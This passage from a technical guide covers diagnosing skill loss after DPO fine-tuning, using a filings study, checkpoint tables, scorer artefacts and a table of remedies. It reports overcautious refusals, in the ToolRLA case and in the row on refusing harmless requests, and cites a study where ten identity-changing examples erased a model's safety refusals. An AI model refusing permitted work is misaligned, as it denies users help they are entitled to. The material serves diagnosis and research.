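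The remedies are also easy to combine. The company in the earlier example trains with LoRA, so it can average its model with the original by multiplying the adapter's contribution, BA, by α. It doesn't need to store a second full model or train further. If the French score recovers at α = 0.5 while the win rate stays above 60%, the company can keep its current data and loss function.

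## Finding out which skill was lost, and when

When a retention score falls, the skill may be lost, hidden or scored wrongly. A team should find out which before it averages weights, adds data or starts another run.

### A worked case with three tasks

In a study of company filings, Yuan tracked three skills through each run and sorted the errors by type. Yuan gave Qwen3.5-4B supervised fine-tuning on 862 examples about filings, then trained it with length-normalised DPO and a retention term. The only trainable weights were in LoRA adapters on 8 of the model's 32 layers, and they made up 0.034% of the model's total.

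The 549 training pairs taught two kinds of preference. In 378 pairs, the chosen response was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shorter version without the figures, dates and section references. In the other 171, both responses called a software tool with the same arguments, but the rejected one named the wrong tool. Yuan repeated the training with eight seeds and tested each model on 160 questions per task. Two of the tasks require answers in JSON, a structured text format that software can read.

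| Task | Required answer | Training pairs for the task | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A company's ticker symbol, a section and a filing date, in JSON | None | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Tool calls | A tool's name and its arguments, in JSON | 171 | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Router | One of five labels for the type of question | None | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

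Yuan set a five-point limit in advance for an equivalence test. Extraction passed, and tool calls narrowly failed because one of their two confidence intervals reached −5.31. Router lost between 17 and 45 points, depending on the seed.

Preference pairs for a task may protect only part of it. Over the eight runs, 45 tool calls went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. In 35 of the 45, the model picked the right tool but gave the wrong ticker symbol. This may be because both responses in each pair had the same arguments, so the pairs never contrasted a right ticker with a wrong one.

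### Following the run through its checkpoints

Yuan saved checkpoints after 20 and 180 updates, and also when the reward margin first reached 1, 3 and 5. This margin is averaged per token and multiplied by beta. The table gives averages over the eight runs, with scores in percent.

| Updates | Reward margin | Extraction | Tool calls | Router | Router: invalid label | Router: valid but wrong label |
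|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 93.8 | not given | not given |
| 20 | 0.8 | 98.8 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| 24–30 | 1.1 | 99.5 | 93.9 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| 84–98 | 3.1 | 98.8 | 89.1 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| 112–138 | 5.1 | 97.9 | 93.0 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| 180 | 6.7 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

Near a margin of 3, the model began to invent labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. It still followed the labels' format, with capital letters and underscores, but no longer always used one of the five valid labels. Invented labels then became less common, which raised router accuracy by about five points, but the model chose the wrong valid label more and more often. A team that tested only the finished model would have missed the temporary rise in invented labels, and one that tracked only total accuracy might have thought the skill was recovering.

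Stopping early would not have solved the problem. After 20 updates, the router score had already fallen 8.6 points and the tool-call score 6.9, and no saved checkpoint kept all three tasks within five points of their starting scores. Yuan used a constant learning rate without a warm-up, so large early steps may have caused some of this loss.

Almost all of the margin came from making the rejected responses less probable. By the end, they had lost 14.2 units of log-probability per token, which makes each token about 1.5 million times less likely on a geometric average. The chosen responses had gained 0.05 units. These figures don't show what damaged the router, because the downward push on rejected text, the upward push on chosen text and the retention term all changed the same weights.

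Yuan also measured the log-probability per token of the correct test answers, which fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for router. Accuracy fell in the same order but not in proportion, with router losing over eight times as much as tool calls. A correct answer changes only when a wrong one becomes more probable. In extraction, wrong sections and tickers lost two to three and a half times as much log-probability as the correct ones, which helps explain why accuracy held up. A team that uses this measure as a low-compute warning should therefore track some plausible wrong answers too.

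Other teams can't adopt the margin of 3 as a danger level, because the margin depends on whether the model's original weights are compressed. Yuan trained and tested the models with those weights compressed to four bits each. With uncompressed weights, the same finished adapters had a margin of about 3 instead of 7.

### A collapse that came from the scoring

At a margin of 3, extraction accuracy also appeared to collapse, to 0.616, because the scorer required strict matching. It was 0.988 when the scorer ignored harmless differences. The model had started to write "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1", which explained 69 of the 72 apparent errors in one run. Yuan noticed the problem in a pilot and set the new scoring rule before the main runs, so their results could not have influenced it.

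Such a difference is harmless to a person, who will understand "1", but a program that looks up "Item 1" may fail. At the final checkpoint, 9% of extraction answers still had the changed form. A line of code can convert them, which is much less work than retraining the model.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes an even larger artefact. The scorer marked 154 of a model's 400 responses correct without a hint, and none of 400 with a wrong hint. Every response marked wrong contained the right answer, but the scorer treated the citation marker after it, which the prompt had asked for, as part of the answer. Once the researchers deleted the marker, all 800 responses were scored as correct. The hint had changed how often the model added the marker, and preference training can change formatting habits in the same way.

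A scorer that is strict about answer format can also hide a loss. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 before training. Spot checks found correct reasoning, but the model did not reliably end with the required answer line. If training teaches a model to write that line, its score can rise even if its reasoning gets worse.

### What the filings study leaves open

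Without a comparison run that omits the retention term, it is unclear whether the term limited the damage to the router or added to it by training the model further on long answers. The rejected responses in the 378 long-answer pairs are shorter and also lack facts, so the pairs don't isolate the effect of length. Yuan tried no other prompts, and a fuller description of the five labels might have restored some of the lost accuracy.

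The results come from one author, one small model, synthetic pairs and three tasks in a single field. Model size could matter. In *FinTrace* (2026), which trained models to use financial tools, DPO slightly lowered the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model but gave a 32-billion-parameter model its largest improvements in final answers. Yuan still has strong evidence that the router declined, since it did so with all eight seeds, but only weak evidence about why.

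### Reading and sorting the wrong answers

A diagnosis should begin with the answers whose scores changed from right to wrong after fine-tuning. Someone reads perhaps 50 of them beside the starting model's answers and sorts them into correct answers in an unexpected form, answers in an unusable format, wrong answers, refusals and unfinished responses. Reading some answers whose scores changed from wrong to right helps show whether the scorer has started marking wrong answers as right.

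The team can then count the format errors over the whole test. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) defines a response error rate for this purpose, the share of responses that do not begin with any valid answer. If f is that share and a is the accuracy among the remaining responses, then

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-f)\,a$$

Most of the router's lost accuracy did not come from format errors. At a margin of 3, f was 0.196 and accuracy was 0.587, so a was 0.73. By the end, accuracy had risen to 0.636 but a had fallen to 0.71. Restricting the model to the five labels would have prevented the format errors, but even if every one had become a correct answer, final accuracy would have been 74.2%, almost 20 points below the start.

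In other cases the format explains much more of the drop. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese and tested them on multiple-choice questions, with instructions to reply with only the letter of the answer. The share of replies that complied was 99% before supervised fine-tuning, 70% after it and 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3% to 77.4%, and 29 of its 84 replies did not start with an option letter. The researchers traced the failure to follow the format to their preference pairs, because they had required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one and had given no credit for following the format.

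The same project shows why a team should count unfinished responses separately. After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model hit the 16,384-token limit on 24.9% of the questions, often because it reached the right answer and then kept rechecking it. DPO halved that share. The model's MMLU score rose by 15.9 points, while its scores in the other four categories changed by −2.3 to +0.5 points. This uneven gain suggests that the model had kept the knowledge but had not been finishing its answers.

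Tests in other languages need a scorer that suits the language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) found that its scorer read 17.500, the Greek way of writing seventeen thousand five hundred, as 17.5. It could also turn the decimal 3,5 into 35. French uses a decimal comma too, so the company in the earlier examples should check how its scorer reads numbers before concluding that its model has become worse at French mathematics.

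### Locating the checkpoint

Once the team knows what kind of error has increased, it can look for when the increase began. If there were several training stages, it should start by testing the model saved at the end of each. The average score of Cheng and colleagues' smaller model was 69.5 before supervised fine-tuning, 49.0 after it and 59.2 after DPO. Comparing only the first and last scores would not have shown that DPO recovered about half of the loss.

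To find out when a skill was lost within a stage, the team needs closely spaced checkpoints. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on adapting DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a dashboard that measured skills every 500 training steps. One check used 200 Python problems and looked for faults such as broken indentation. If the score kept falling, the developers could pause training, inspect recent data or change the data mixture. A preference run on a small dataset may end before step 500, as Yuan's did. For a run that short, checkpoints after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 updates would be more useful, with extra ones around any sharp drop.

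A drop in the middle of a run may also be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, a model trained only on new facts first lost access to old ones, then recovered many of them without seeing them again, and finally forgot them slowly. The researchers attribute the sudden loss to a shift that moved the internal representations of all the old facts together, and the slow loss to separate changes in each one. The router's burst of invented labels followed a similar pattern, but nobody has tested whether it has the same cause.

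The best comparison is between checkpoints from one run. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated a supervised fine-tuning run with three seeds, the average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. A team that had also changed the data between two such runs could easily have mistaken this variation for an effect of the data.

### Testing whether the skill is still there

The team should next try a clearer prompt on both the trained model and the starting model. Suppose accuracy fell from 90% to 70% with the old prompt. If the new prompt gives 92% before training and 90% after it, most of the loss was in how the model responded to the old wording. If it gives 98% and 78%, the new prompt raised both scores but the loss is as large as before.

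Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their models lost 3.0 points on common-sense questions. When they asked for only the letter of the answer, the trained model instead scored 1.7 points higher than the starting model. But on their logic questions, the same kind of prompt lowered the starting model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A team should therefore choose a prompt that works well for the starting model on the skill being tested.

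A model that fails a prompt may still have the skill being tested. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models, trained to reason in Greek, was asked to reason in English about a question in Greek and failed to do so all 1,000 times. It still reasoned in English when the question was in English, so it had kept that skill but lost the ability to follow the instruction. Another version, trained on matching Greek and English examples, followed the instruction 44.8% of the time, which suggests that the first model's one-sided training data was a cause.

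A short round of retraining is a stronger test of whether a skill was lost than a prompt is. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* reports that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But refusing is a simple habit that a model could learn afresh from ten examples. The test is more convincing when the retraining data doesn't contain the knowledge being tested, as in the study's main experiment.

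### Matching symptoms to remedies

The table lists common symptoms, each with a likely cause and the remedy to try first. Several of the causes are only plausible explanations, so the check in the third column should come before any retraining.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score falls, but the answers look right | The scorer rejects a new form of answer | Rescore both models with a more tolerant scorer | Correct the scorer, or convert the answers with code |
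| The starting model also scores differently from before | A test setting has changed | Rerun a test whose result is known | Restore the setting and discard the new scores |
| Answers are correct but ignore a length or format instruction | Chosen responses are usually longer | Compare lengths and formats within the pairs | Add pairs whose chosen response follows the instruction |
| The model invents labels or fields | It no longer keeps to the permitted list | Count invalid and wrong answers separately | Restrict the output to the list |
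| Valid answers are increasingly wrong | Training has weakened the skill or access to it | Try a clearer prompt, then brief retraining | Add general data for that skill |
| Responses run until they reach the token limit | The model repeats itself or cannot end its reasoning | Count the responses that reach the limit | Prefer complete, concise responses in the pairs |
| The model refuses harmless requests | The pairs reward caution too often | Read the refusals and the pairs most like them | Add pairs that prefer a helpful answer to a refusal |
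| The model refuses fewer unsafe requests | Similar refusals have lost probability together | Track the log-probability of the chosen refusals | Remove the most similar pairs |
| Several skills fall within the first few updates | The early steps are too large | Test checkpoints from the start of the run | Lower the learning rate or add a warm-up |
| Skills fall in one language only | The general data lack that language | Test the same questions in English | Add checked examples in that language |

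### Changing one thing

If an earlier checkpoint meets all the limits, the team can use it. Otherwise it should rerun the training with a single change, so that it can tell what caused any improvement. In *ToolRLA* (2026), an assistant refused too readily in 8% of cases after DPO on 2,038 pairs about regulatory compliance. The developers added about 300 pairs that preferred helpful answers to overcautious ones and raised beta from 0.1 to 0.2, and the rate fell to 1.5%. Because they made both changes at once, another team can't tell from this result whether to collect more pairs or raise beta.

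In the filings study, the most practical change would be to replay router examples during DPO, which would require no new data because the supervised fine-tuning data already contained 130 of them. A run without the retention term would be more informative about the cause, and a run with a lower learning rate would test whether the early steps were too large.

Any of these comparisons would need several seeds. The router's final accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across Yuan's eight runs, so a ten-point gain between two single runs could well be luck. With eight runs with replay and eight without, the standard error of the difference would be about four points, and a ten-point gain would be good evidence that replay had helped.
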